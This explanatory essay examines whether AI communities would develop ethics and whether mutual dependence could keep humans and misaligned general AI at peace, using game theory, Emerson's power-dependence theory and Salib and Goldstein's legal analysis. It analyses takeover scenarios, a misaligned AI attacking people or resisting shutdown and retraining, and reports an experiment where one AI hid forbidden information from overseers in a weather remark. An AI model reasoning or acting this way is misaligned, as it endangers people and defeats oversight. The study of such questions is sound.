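# Mutual dependence between humans and general AI, and the ethics of AI communities

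## Two hopes for living with general AI, and the ideas they use

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people and pursue long plans on its own. Several companies are trying to build it, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that it will have the goals its makers intend. A system is misaligned when it has goals that its makers, or the people it affects, do not want it to have. Much of the research on this problem is about giving systems the right goals. A smaller body of work assumes that some systems will be misaligned anyway and examines the circumstances in which they would act: how many other AI systems there would be, how those systems would respond to one that broke its word, and what any of them would lose if people were gone.

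Two hopes recur in that work, and people often hold both. The first is that many general AI systems living as a community would develop varied interests and a working morality. For this reason, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed deliberately building such a community. The second is that humans and AI systems would come to need each other, so neither would gain by attacking the other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base a version of this hope on contracts and trade.

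These are separate claims, since peace through need does not require anyone to be good. Political scientist Robert Axelrod gives an example in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), at the start of the part titled "Cooperation Without Friendship or Foresight". In the trenches of the First World War, enemy units that faced each other for months fell into a system of live and let live. AI systems with no moral sense might leave people in peace for similar reasons. AI systems might also hold to a morality that covers people while needing nothing from them, as some people go to trouble for animals they have no use for.

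An AI morality would protect people only if it covered them. AI systems could keep their promises to each other and still disregard people, just as a gang of burglars can divide its takings fairly while robbing households. The systems would then have developed ethics, but people would be no safer. Mutual need would protect people whatever AI systems thought of them, but only while the need lasted, and possibly on poor terms.

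### One power or several

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives the name "singleton" to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would each be a singleton. A multipolar world has several powerful agents, none of which controls the rest.

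Both hopes assume a multipolar world. A morality that develops among peers requires other agents whose objections carry some weight. Mutual need restrains a party only if the other can withhold what it supplies. A singleton might keep using human labour for a long time, but it would not have to bargain for it, because it would control territory and could put down any threat.

A million AI systems under one ultimate authority would still be a singleton, because Bostrom allows that a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. He also describes how a moral code could produce a singleton. The code would tell its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents had adopted it, and could detect and punish breaches, the remaining agents would have a selfish reason to join. If the code were prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour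 across the whole of society, the result would be a singleton. This complicates the hope for an AI morality. If an AI community's code spread that far, it could end the balance of powers in which the community grew up, and the position of people would then depend on what the code happened to require about them.

A multipolar world has its own dangers. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could stop arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop by themselves. But he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, with no rival left to overtake it or take in its refugees. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies had grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. That is an extrapolation, and he presented it as his opinion on an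 open question. If he is right, both hopes describe a temporary phase.

### When it pays to keep faith

Arguments about whether self-interested parties will cooperate usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the RAND Corporation, tried the game out on two colleagues in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry last revised in 2025, illustrates it with a swap. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one; either would like best of all to have both. Each must decide whether to hand a cap over, and neither can make the other deliver. Handing it over is cooperating and keeping it is defecting. With the customary numbers, the payoffs are these, the row player's first:

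| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason correctly end with 1 apiece when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Game theorists call defection the dominant strategy and mutual defection a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own move. Salib and Goldstein argue that, under present law, humans and general AI would be in a dilemma with this structure, where defecting means disabling or destroying the other side.

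The incentives change if the same two players expect to meet again. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It can represent either the chance that there will be a next round or how much the player cares about later payoffs, since the mathematics is the same. Suppose both players adopt GRIM, a strategy of permanent retaliation in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

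A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because the other will never cooperate again:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so

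*w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At 0.5, cooperation and a breach are both worth 6. At 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and a breach 14, while at 0.25 cooperation is worth 4 and a breach about 5.3. The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus what the cheater loses in each later round, so cooperation gets easier to sustain as the one-time gain shrinks or the later loss grows. The calculation is the same in every round, so a player who has no reason to cheat in one round has none in later rounds.

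The condition shows that cooperation can last but doesn't guarantee that it will. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however much they care about the future, because neither would gain by cooperating alone. The mathematics also doesn't determine which equilibrium two real parties would reach.

It also depends on assumptions that may fail between humans and AI. The players have to expect to meet again. If both know which round is the last, they will defect in it, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. They also have to recognize breaches correctly. Under permanent retaliation, one honest mistake ends cooperation for good. Mistakes also harm milder strategies such as tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, but when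 two players using it each have even a small chance of error, their average payoff over a long game falls to that of players choosing at random. With these numbers, that is 2.25 rather than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

The third assumption, that neither player can end the game by destroying the other, matters most here, because a destroyed player cannot retaliate. In the formula above, the 1 is the payoff a cheat receives after the breach. A party that destroys its partner escapes punishment and instead receives whatever it can get alone, *x*, so the condition becomes *w* ≥ 2 / (5 − *x*). If *x* is 2, the weight on the future must be at least two-thirds. If *x* is 3, the same as the payoff from cooperation, the weight must be 1, and if *x* is any higher, no weight is enough. (This leaves out the attacker's losses and the chance that the attack fails, both of which favour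 peace.) Caring about the future therefore does not make a party safe to live beside. A very patient AI system that would do better alone has *more* reason to attack, because it gives more weight to the later gains.

### What it means to need someone

A party's outside option is what it can get without its partner. Richard Emerson built a sociological theory around much the same idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defined A's dependence on B as rising with how much A wants the things B controls, and falling with how easily A could get them elsewhere, taking into account the burden of switching. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set this equal to B's dependence on A.

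Power therefore belongs to a relation, and calling someone powerful is meaningless without saying over whom. Great ability doesn't guarantee power. An AI system that outthinks every engineer alive still depends on engineers if only they can keep its electricity running. People who do enormously valuable work have no power over anyone if a machine could take over that work next week at little cost. Emerson asked whether a society ranks physicists above plumbers because their work is more important or because they are harder to replace, and he thought scarcity was the decisive factor.

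Emerson's main example is two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. Neither A nor B has changed, and B wants to play as much as before, but A can now play with C instead. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, without either child necessarily understanding why. A robot able to do the engineers' work would be in C's position.

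For peace, the dependence between two sides has to be strong as well as balanced. Two casual acquaintances may depend on each other equally, but so little that either could walk away without regret. Mutual dependence here means that each side would lose much if the other were gone, because it has no good substitute.

They also have to stay high, and Emerson's theory gives a reason to doubt that they will. He held that unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. The weaker party can learn to want less of what the stronger party provides, find another source of it, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or close off the stronger party's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union. People could use some of these methods to keep a place beside AI. But AI systems could use them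 too, and if they found another source of what people provide, they would no longer need people for it.

### Conventions, norms and conscience

Talk of AI systems "developing ethics" can mean at least three things, which a bus queue illustrates. People line up to the left of the sign because others do, and nobody gains by starting a second line on the right. This is a convention, a shared way of acting that each person follows because the others do, with no penalty needed. People can gain a seat by pushing in, so a norm is needed to prevent it. A norm is a shared standard of conduct, kept up by the expectation that others will penalise a breach, even if only with a glare. Someone who could slip ahead of a distracted stranger with nobody else watching, but waits anyway, has an internalised norm, a standard kept even when no one would notice or punish a breach.

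Permanent retaliation can support a norm, but it does not lead agents to internalise it. This matters for people's safety because a norm that an agent has not internalised restrains it only where somebody can detect and punish a breach. If people lost either ability, they would have to rely on AI systems having internalised the norm, or on other AI systems enforcing it for them. Emerson described a group's norms as demands that its members collectively make of each member, and he treated internalisation as the ideal case, in which members make those demands of themselves. His account does not guarantee that a group's norms will protect non-members.

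A morality that arose among AI systems would be emergent behaviour, which Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) define in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* as behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and could not be deduced from the parts alone. They add that good behaviour in each component does not ensure a good result overall, so testing AI systems one at a time would not reveal what a community of them will do. In December 2025 they wrote that no software agent yet set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. The "varied interests" in the hope for an AI community would have to go beyond such developer-given goals.

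Some people expect that a community of AI systems would develop ethics. Others think humans and AI could keep the peace by needing each other, and a third group thinks AI systems would cooperate among themselves and leave humans out. They disagree about whether AI systems would be many, different and evenly matched; whether groups of AI agents develop norms that sustain cooperation; how such groups treat outsiders; how long AI systems would need people; and whether mutual dependence has kept the peace between nations and between species.

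## The case that a community of AI systems would develop ethics

AI systems could develop a morality without anyone writing a moral code and installing it. Systems that did different work would come to want different things, which would lead to disputes. If they met often and none could overpower the others, most would do better with rules than without. Systems that kept the rules reliably would find more partners, and whoever built the next systems would copy the reliable ones. After enough rounds of this, the tendency to keep rules would be built into the systems, and they would keep them even when nobody was watching.

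Several people have contributed parts of this argument, and many did so before large language models existed. Some want machines with a conscience, while others would be content with machines that keep each other in check, whatever their private goals.

### Different work, different interests

A human parent cares about a child for the child's own sake, even though such care evolved only as a means of leaving descendants. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* uses this example to explain how AI systems might acquire interests. It calls a goal that serves as a means to something else an instrumental goal, and a goal cared about for its own sake a felt goal. As markets grow, work divides into narrower specialities, each with its own instrumental goals, and the institute sees no reason why these should not become felt goals too. An AI system that maintained a power grid might come to care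 about the condition of the lines, and one that sold the electricity might care about never interrupting supply. They would then disagree about when to switch a line off for repairs.

But parental care became a felt goal because parents who had it left more descendants. Some process would have to make protecting the lines a felt goal for the grid system, such as training that rewarded it for protecting them even against instructions. If the system dropped that goal as soon as its operator gave it another, it would be doing a job without any interest of its own. According to Darius and colleagues, AI systems were still in that position in December 2025.

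Disputes can arise from much smaller differences. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall points out that if two agents can use the same resource, each will prefer to have it for itself unless their goals are identical. This holds even if both were programmed to seek the good of humanity, because their specific goals could still differ widely. A thousand copies of one system with the same goal, though, would have few disputes and little need to develop rules for settling them.

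### Rules among rough equals

Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist whom Goertzel and Pitt cite for this part of the argument, expected AI systems to want rules because fighting would waste so much. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) considers intelligent entities that can alter their own physical structure. If two of them came into conflict, each would make itself as complicated as it could, so that its rival had to use resources to sense and predict it. Omohundro called this "Mutually Assured Distraction". Since all sides would lose resources this way, all would have a reason to prefer peace.

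Omohundro also thought that the parties need not be equals, because posing a problem is often far easier than solving it. A computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A weaker entity might therefore defend itself by posing problems that a stronger one would need too many resources to solve. Omohundro claims this only for "some range of weaker entities", and only on the assumption that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. This assumption is probably weaker than he needs, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, whereas a defender would have to produce hard cases every time. A stronger party might also avoid having to solve the problem at all, for example by cutting off the defender's electricity.

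Someone would also have to enforce the peace. Omohundro's slides start with driving on the right, a largely self-enforcing convention, but he wanted his contracts to withstand malicious members, collusion and deception as well. The participants would enforce the contracts by monitoring each other, acting in groups against offenders, and punishing those who failed to punish. He added that the community must limit the power of any individual, so he expected it to have to maintain rough equality among its members.

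The slides also note that some social contracts go against every member's preferences. If members punish anyone who goes easy on an offender, they may all enforce a rule that none of them likes, for fear of being punished themselves. Repeated disputes among equals could therefore lead to rules that are stable but not good.

Rules also have to get started, perhaps among agents that keep none. The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma give an idea of how hard that is. Put the weight on the next round at 0.9, and suppose that almost every agent always defects. Two defectors each earn 10 over the whole game. A newcomer that cooperates until betrayed earns 30 with another of its kind and 9 with a defector, since it gets nothing in the first round and then defects as well. If a fraction *p* of its dealings are with its own kind, it does better than the defectors around it when

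30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

which means that *p* must be above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. At a weight of 0.5, the same calculation gives 20 per cent. Axelrod drew attention to results of this sort because they mean that a small cluster of cooperators can establish itself in a hostile population, so long as its members deal with each other often enough.

### Correcting a member that goes wrong

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommend nine ways to make AGI more likely to treat people well, having decided that no method could guarantee it. One is a "mutually supportive community of AGIs" whose members share roughly similar ethics, so that if one starts to go wrong, the others can correct it. This is a weaker claim than saying a community would develop ethics, because the members have their ethics before the correcting begins. Those ethics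 would have to come from other items on the list, such as moral teaching suited to each stage of a system's development.

Goertzel and Pitt concede that the community gives no protection if one member suddenly becomes far more intelligent and its ethics change at the same time. Among a hundred equals, an offender faces ninety-nine times its own strength. If its strength multiplies by two hundred before the others react, it has about twice their combined strength. Goertzel and Pitt hope that in a large and mostly uniform network, one member would struggle to seize enough resources before the rest responded. They compare this to the file-sharing system BitTorrent and the digital currency Bitcoin, which keep working properly as long as most of their nodes follow the original design. How reassuring this is depends on how fast a member could gain strength, and on whether members that are so alike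 would have the same fault.

Correction would be easier if members could inspect each other's minds, so Goertzel and Pitt favour designs that store knowledge in explicit form. For this purpose, their ideal is Cyc, which stores knowledge as logical statements in a standard vocabulary, so one copy could easily follow another's reasoning. They acknowledged that most AGI researchers doubted such a system could ever become very capable. Their own project, OpenCog, mixed explicit knowledge with the kind found in neural networks. It also had a design, not yet implemented in 2012, for translating one copy's thoughts into another's terms. The most capable systems since then have been large neural networks, whose knowledge lies in billions of numerical weights that neither people nor other AI systems can simply read. Members of a present-day community would therefore have to judge each other mostly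 by conduct.

David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, proposes that AI systems hold one another accountable as rivals. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, rejects the usual pictures of AI as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful machine. WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* sets out his alternative, a population of separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel" in a particular piece of hardware. Customers and other AI systems could check the kernel and refuse to do business with any system that lacked one. A system that exposed wrongdoing would earn memory, processing power or other resources. Fixed identities matter because software can copy itself, split and merge, and a bad reputation does not punish an agent that can drop its name and start again.

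Brin compares this to lawyers who hold each other accountable as opponents. The arrangement's main attraction is that it might keep working after AI systems became too fast for human regulators to follow. He does not trust built-in ethical codes, because he expects clever machines to evade them as human predators have always evaded religious law. He therefore proposes norms and enforcement that do not rely on AI systems having a conscience. He mentions two reasons AI systems would take part, the prospect of citizenship and their own interest in avoiding both chaos and tyranny. The second would apply equally in an AI society that ignored human complaints. He wants people to have a continuing say in what counts as bad behaviour, but does not explain how they would keep it once they could no longer follow the disputes.

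Brin admits that he does not know whether reciprocal competition will work, though he thinks nothing else can. In *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities* (2026), he still calls it the only method that ever tamed human predators. In an interview about his book, *AIlien Minds* (2026), he argued for giving every agent a unique digital licence and setting "white hat" AI systems against the bad ones, according to Techstrong TV's summary, *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026).

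The Foresight Institute's argument relies on every agent being small relative to the rest of the world. A small agent among many gains from a framework that lets it call on the others' work, so it has an interest in upholding that framework. The institute takes as its model the United States Constitution, which set institutions against each other instead of trusting any of them to have the right goals. On this view, people need not worry about what AI systems want as long as the systems can get it only through voluntary dealings. But the institute accepts that the arrangement could fail if one entity grew so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger.

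### A reputation worth keeping

Agents have a further reason to keep their word if others choose partners based on their records. Hall expects AI systems to be better at this than people, because they could keep track of many more individuals in much greater detail. Honest systems could then seek each other out and prosper, as tit for tat did in Axelrod's tournaments. Small differences in reliability would matter a lot, since large jobs depend on many agents. If a job depends on fifty agents and each keeps its word 99% of the time, the whole job comes out as agreed about 61% of the time. If each keeps its word 99.9% of the time, the job comes out as agreed about 95% of the time.

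AI systems might even prove in advance that they would keep a promise. Foresight Institute describes agents that publish their source code, so that a prospective partner can verify how they will respond to an offer before making it. It cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that such agents might cooperate where one would normally expect them not to. This kind of proof could partly replace a reputation, which takes time to build. However, it suits programs simple enough for another program to prove things about, and large neural networks are not. The institute warns that AI agents might out-cooperate humans because people cannot publish their source code.

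Agents can also evade inspection. Foresight Institute recounts an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which one AI system passed forbidden inside information to another, disguised as a remark about the weather.

### From reputation to conscience

Concern for reputation restrains an agent when others might find out what it did. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, tries to explain how agents could come to keep rules even when no one would find out. He describes a moral code as a set of rules that get people to act against their own interest and common sense, and that have tended to make societies prosper. New rules may arise more or less at random. Groups that happen to adopt useful ones grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, and nobody has to understand why the rules work. A code that people dropped whenever it was inconvenient would not last long enough to spread. Hall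 concludes that the process requires people to feel that right and wrong go deeper than convenience.

Something similar could happen to machines because, as Hall says elsewhere, a design that works better is more likely to reach the next generation. He thinks AI systems left to themselves would eventually evolve consciences in this way. But it would take many AI societies, most of which would die off because they spent too much time fighting each other, and people would have to live alongside these failures. Hall does not want to wait for that, so he urges people to build consciences into machines from the start.

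The outcome also depends on who selects the systems and what they can observe. Hall expects corporate AI systems to start out aggressive and selfish, and military ones to have motives he finds equally disturbing. A company that profits when its system cheats outsiders has a reason to order more like it. Customers who want honesty can reward only the honesty they observe, so a system that behaves well only when watched may sell as well as one that has internalised the norm. A habit of honesty could still be more successful, because working out each time whether a breach would be discovered takes effort and sometimes goes wrong. But that advantage would shrink as systems got better at the calculation, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

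Some people think intelligence itself would lead AI systems to develop ethics. According to Goertzel and Pitt, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that friendly AI was essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. Hall makes a similar case, saying that criminals tend to have lower IQs and citing World Bank figures from 2006 on the sources of national wealth. In high-income countries, intangible capital, which includes education and the rule of law, made up about $353,000 of an average $439,000 in wealth per person. In low-income countries, it made up about $4,400 of $7,500.

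These figures are evidence that lawful societies are richer, but not that a clever member of one will refrain from cheating. The link between crime and IQ is a correlation among humans, who all have much the same emotions and upbringing. An agent can also understand that honesty is usually in its interest without valuing honesty when it isn't. This objection has roots in David Hume.

Hall also considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. He hopes that some traits would survive because no sensible system would want to lose them. An AI that understood economics and game theory would not see forgetting them as an improvement, and it would be unlikely to give up the ability to make guarantees that others trust. He includes self-interest among these traits and sees some good in it, since a community can reward or punish an agent that cares what happens to itself. These traits give an AI system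 reason to remain trustworthy as long as it needs others to trust it.

### How far the human precedent carries over

Humans developed morality while living in groups, and this is the main evidence that any agents can. Axelrod's tournaments suggest that part of the process does not depend on being human, because the contestants were computer programs. After the second tournament, he simulated what would happen if each program became more common in proportion to its score. A program that did well against opponents that were easy to exploit spread at first, then dwindled as those opponents disappeared, while tit for tat kept its lead. But the programs could not change their strategies partway through, become stronger than their opponents or get rid of them, and a general AI might do all of these things. Hall, who relies on the tournaments, concedes that AI systems may differ in ability far more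 than people do, especially if an early lead brings more resources, and that this could remove the pressure to reciprocate.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello's interdependence hypothesis holds that human morality began when early humans came to depend on working together to get food. Each then had a stake in the welfare of its partners, and a forager who took too much risked finding nobody to forage with. Later, as groups grew and competed with each other, the expectations between partners widened into norms for the whole group. If he is right, morality grew out of need, and a community of AI systems would share that starting point only if its members depended on each other, perhaps for computing power or specialised skills. A system that could copy another's skills, or run more copies of itself, could get help without being a good partner. The hypothesis also implies that such a morality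 would cover partners first, so it would matter whether humans were among them.

Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that any animal "endowed with well-marked social instincts", among which he counted the affection between parents and offspring, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as well developed as ours. A slide in Schaich Borg, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, quotes this passage without the condition about social instincts, which makes the claim appear to cover any sufficiently intelligent animal. AI systems may have no equivalent of those instincts.

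Foresight Institute describes how people imagine others' reactions before they act, and how the resulting shame can keep them from breaking a rule. It expects that building artificial agents with an equivalent will be difficult. Eve Poole argues in Discover's *What to Do About a Problem Like AI* that AI developers left out emotion and intuition because they considered them superfluous, even though these promote reciprocal altruism.

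Hall answers that evolution used strong emotions for jobs that institutions can do better. A thirst for revenge deters attackers in a lawless place, but a police force does so more efficiently, and anger is a handicap in most modern dealings. This answer works well for emotions that lead people to punish others, but it is less convincing for shame and guilt, which restrain people whom the police will never catch. Waser came to treat this as a design question, and in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* asks whether a safe AI needs moral emotions that it can no more modify than humans can modify theirs.

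Humans also spend their childhoods learning rules from people stronger than they are. Hall thinks a machine would lose little by not having a childhood, because babies start out selfish and their elders have to train them out of it, whereas a machine could start out nice and learn selfishness only if its situation demanded it. He thinks long life would also help keep AI systems ethical, since a system that expected to exist forever would have to hide a misdeed forever. But a system with a backup copy may have less to fear from punishment than a human does.

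The best reply to these doubts is that AI systems would not have to develop morality from nothing. Hall argued that they would consist entirely of human ideas, without our animal heritage, and could absorb the whole of moral philosophy. Developers have since done something like this by training large language models on vast amounts of human writing. These models can discuss fairness and promise-keeping in detail without having had a childhood, but a competent swindler can discuss them too. Brin objected in January 2026 that the training material also contains countless counterexamples to the values developers try to teach. On Hall's own theory, moral codes govern people because human brains predispose them to learn and obey such codes. Human writing supplies the codes but may not supply this predisposition. Developers can try to train that in as well, but then the ethics would come from the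 training, and the community would只 maintain them. This is close to what Goertzel and Pitt proposed, and it is easier to defend than the idea that a community would produce ethics by itself.

Even if a community of AI systems developed ethics, its morality might differ from ours. Goertzel (2002) thought it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect AGI systems to share our moral system, given how much human cultures differ despite their common biology. He thought compassion was the key to AGI systems treating humans well, and hoped that broad values like compassion would survive repeated self-modification better than a specific rule about being good to people. But he called these ideas speculations, and doubted that anyone could program a system from the start to recognise happiness in others, which he thought it would have to learn from experience.

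Hall worried that if AI systems turned out to be more moral than people, more honest and less selfish, they might refuse to deal with us. He thought we would deserve it, but he hoped that most people would eventually raise their standards enough to earn the machines' company.

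## The case that humans and AI could keep the peace by needing each other

An AI system with no moral concern for people could still have a reason to leave them in peace if they supplied something it did not want to lose. People would need a similar reason to leave the AI system alone, or they might attack it out of fear or replace it with one they liked better. Some writers expect such reasons to arise on their own, because very unequal parties often coexist. Others want institutions to create these reasons. The most developed version of the argument relies on contract law.

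### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

In an unfinished parable by Bostrom, sparrows plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. Kiel Brennan-Marquez responds with a parable about bees in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. In 10,000 BC, some bees notice that humans are becoming more capable and warn the others that humans may one day enslave or destroy them. He argues that the bees would have been right to see a risk but would have overestimated it. Humans did become able to wipe out bees, but had no reason to, because bees pollinate plants and would be hard to replace. People now protect bees from other threats out of self-interest.

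A predator may also spare animals that are useful to it. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. Zoologists' leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. Brennan-Marquez thinks a misaligned general AI might find similar uses for people. If it wanted a rare orchid, it might find hiring people to look for it cheaper than building an army of robots. It might also keep people around in case they became useful later. He accepts that some of these arrangements would amount to farming us, and points out that domesticated Bengal cats no longer have to look for food. But a cat's owner also decides whether it may breed and how long it lives, so being useful to a much stronger party gives the weaker one some protection but little control over how it is treated.

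Brennan-Marquez describes two other ways that unequal parties avoid catastrophe. One is avoidance. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but it is easier for a swimmer to move away than to exterminate jellyfish. The other is indifference, which is how people treat plankton, and he considers it the most plausible model for general AI. His essay is therefore mostly an argument that AI might leave people alone without needing them.

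He also denies that greater ability makes catastrophe more likely. An AI system that could destroy people more easily could also avoid them or cooperate with them more easily, so its choice would depend on which option was easiest. If divers had a weapon that killed jellyfish instantly, they would probably use it only on the ones in their way. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from ability alone that an AI system would attack. But it gives no reason to think that all three options would become easier at the same rate, and an AI system that learned to replace human workers would lose a reason to cooperate without gaining a reason to avoid people.

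The historical record is also only partly reassuring. Humans live peacefully alongside countless sea creatures largely because they want nothing from the places where those creatures live. Rainforest species have fared much worse, as Brennan-Marquez acknowledges, because people wanted the land. An AI system that wanted energy, metals or land would be competing with people for them. Unlike sea creatures, people might also build a competing superintelligence. *But why would the AI kill us?* raises this as an objection to the idea that an AI system would leave people alone, and adds that getting rid of them would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt. An AI system would have to need people quite badly to accept that risk.

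### Building the need into institutions

People might try to create mutual need instead of hoping for it. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, the philosopher Simon Friederich (2023) begins with the danger of general AI that always tries to do what its operators want. Such AI would give them enormous power, which they could use for conquest or to set up a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. The first operators might be benevolent, but they could change their minds, and others would eventually replace them. Friederich therefore thinks this danger would last as long as the AI did. The danger of catastrophic misalignment, by contrast, would mostly pass once developers had learned to prevent it.

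Friederich's remedy is AI that serves no particular operator and resists anyone who tries to take it over. He wants societies to develop it over generations, as they have developed universities, energy systems and constitutional courts. Universities have norms, such as organised scepticism, that help them resist powerful people who want to use them for their own ends. He would give AI systems similar norms, along with respect for human and civil rights. Such systems would probably form some preferences of their own, perhaps for certain kinds of art or for people to live outside big cities. He calls the arrangement symbiosis because the AI would improve human lives and people would freely satisfy most of its preferences.

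This would make people depend on AI much as they now depend on electricity, but it is less clear that AI would depend on people. A preference for smaller cities would protect city-dwellers only if the AI had no other way to move them. In Emerson's terms, the AI would have the power because people would need it far more than it needed them. Friederich's proposal relies for safety mostly on the character that designers give the AI. If they got that wrong, the AI's need for people might not be strong enough to restrain it.

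His comparison with a constitutional court suggests how to make the dependence more equal. A court has no army and relies on officials to carry out its rulings. AI systems that could make decisions but needed people to carry them out would have a strong reason to keep those people alive and willing to help. To maintain this dependence, somebody would have to prevent the systems from acquiring robots that could do the work instead.

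*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) makes this kind of supervision an explicit condition. It proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", borrowing the term mutualism from ecology, where it means a relation between two species that benefits both. Humans and AI would specialise and supply each other's needs, under institutions that kept the relation reciprocal and reversible. Reversibility matters because it lets a party go back to managing without its partner.

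Chakraborty expresses the theory as a system of equations covering physical, psychological and social relations. The equations include benefits from exchange, penalties for conflict and a governance term that steadies the system. In the simulations, well-governed mutualism scores highly on an index of coexistence, and neither side dominates significantly. With too little or too much governance, one side may dominate, both may get stuck in a relationship that benefits them little, or AI may lose the freedom to develop. The paper also concludes that close ties without governance can make domination more likely, which conflicts with the hope that mutual benefit alone would keep the peace.

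These results follow from equations that Chakraborty chose, so they show that the theory is coherent, but not that real humans and AI systems would behave this way. The equations also assume that governance is available to steady the relation, but an actual regulator would have to rely on people, AI systems or both for expertise and enforcement. If it came to rely mainly on AI, it could no longer reverse the relation it was supposed to supervise.

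### Why attack pays under present law

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, start with current law. They consider AI systems that are at least partly misaligned, can anticipate what others will do, and have what they call moderate power, meaning some chance of defeating humanity but also a real risk of losing.

The law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. The company owns all of the system's time and everything it earns, so it loses money whenever the system pursues a goal of its own. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company therefore has a reason to switch the first system off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goal, which gives the system a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police, the courts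 and perhaps the army would take the company's side, and they would share the danger of a shutdown that benefits the company.

Neither side could safely launch a limited attack. An AI system that killed only the chief executive who was about to shut it down would soon face a much larger group of people. Humans who disabled a system only temporarily would have to expect retaliation. Salib and Goldstein therefore define an attack as an attempt to disable or destroy the other side permanently, and include total control of an AI system among the ways humans could do this. The alternative is to ignore the other side and pursue one's own goals. They assign these payoffs, the AI's first:

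| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they ignore it. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each.

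Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects four assumptions: a winner gains the resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of what there is to win, it is better to strike than to be struck, and two attacks destroy more than one. The dilemma also requires that each side gain more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by leaving it alone. If a surprise attack yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer to ignore an opponent that ignored it, and two sides that trusted each other could live in peace. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be an assurance game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because scholars often use it to model conflict and it is the hardest case to solve, so the model does not show that war is the likely outcome.

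In their view, threatening AI systems with punishment would not help. A system that already expects humans to switch it off has nothing more to fear from a court, and it cannot pay a fine because it owns nothing.

### Why a right to stay switched on would not be enough

If fear of being switched off is the problem, the simplest remedy would be to forbid it. Salib and Goldstein examine a law that would prevent companies from permanently deleting an AI system or changing its goals without its consent. They call protections of this sort basic negative rights. A company could still make the system work for it all day, so the choice for humans is now whether to exploit the system or ignore it, and the system can either attack or obey. The AI's payoffs again come first:

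| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

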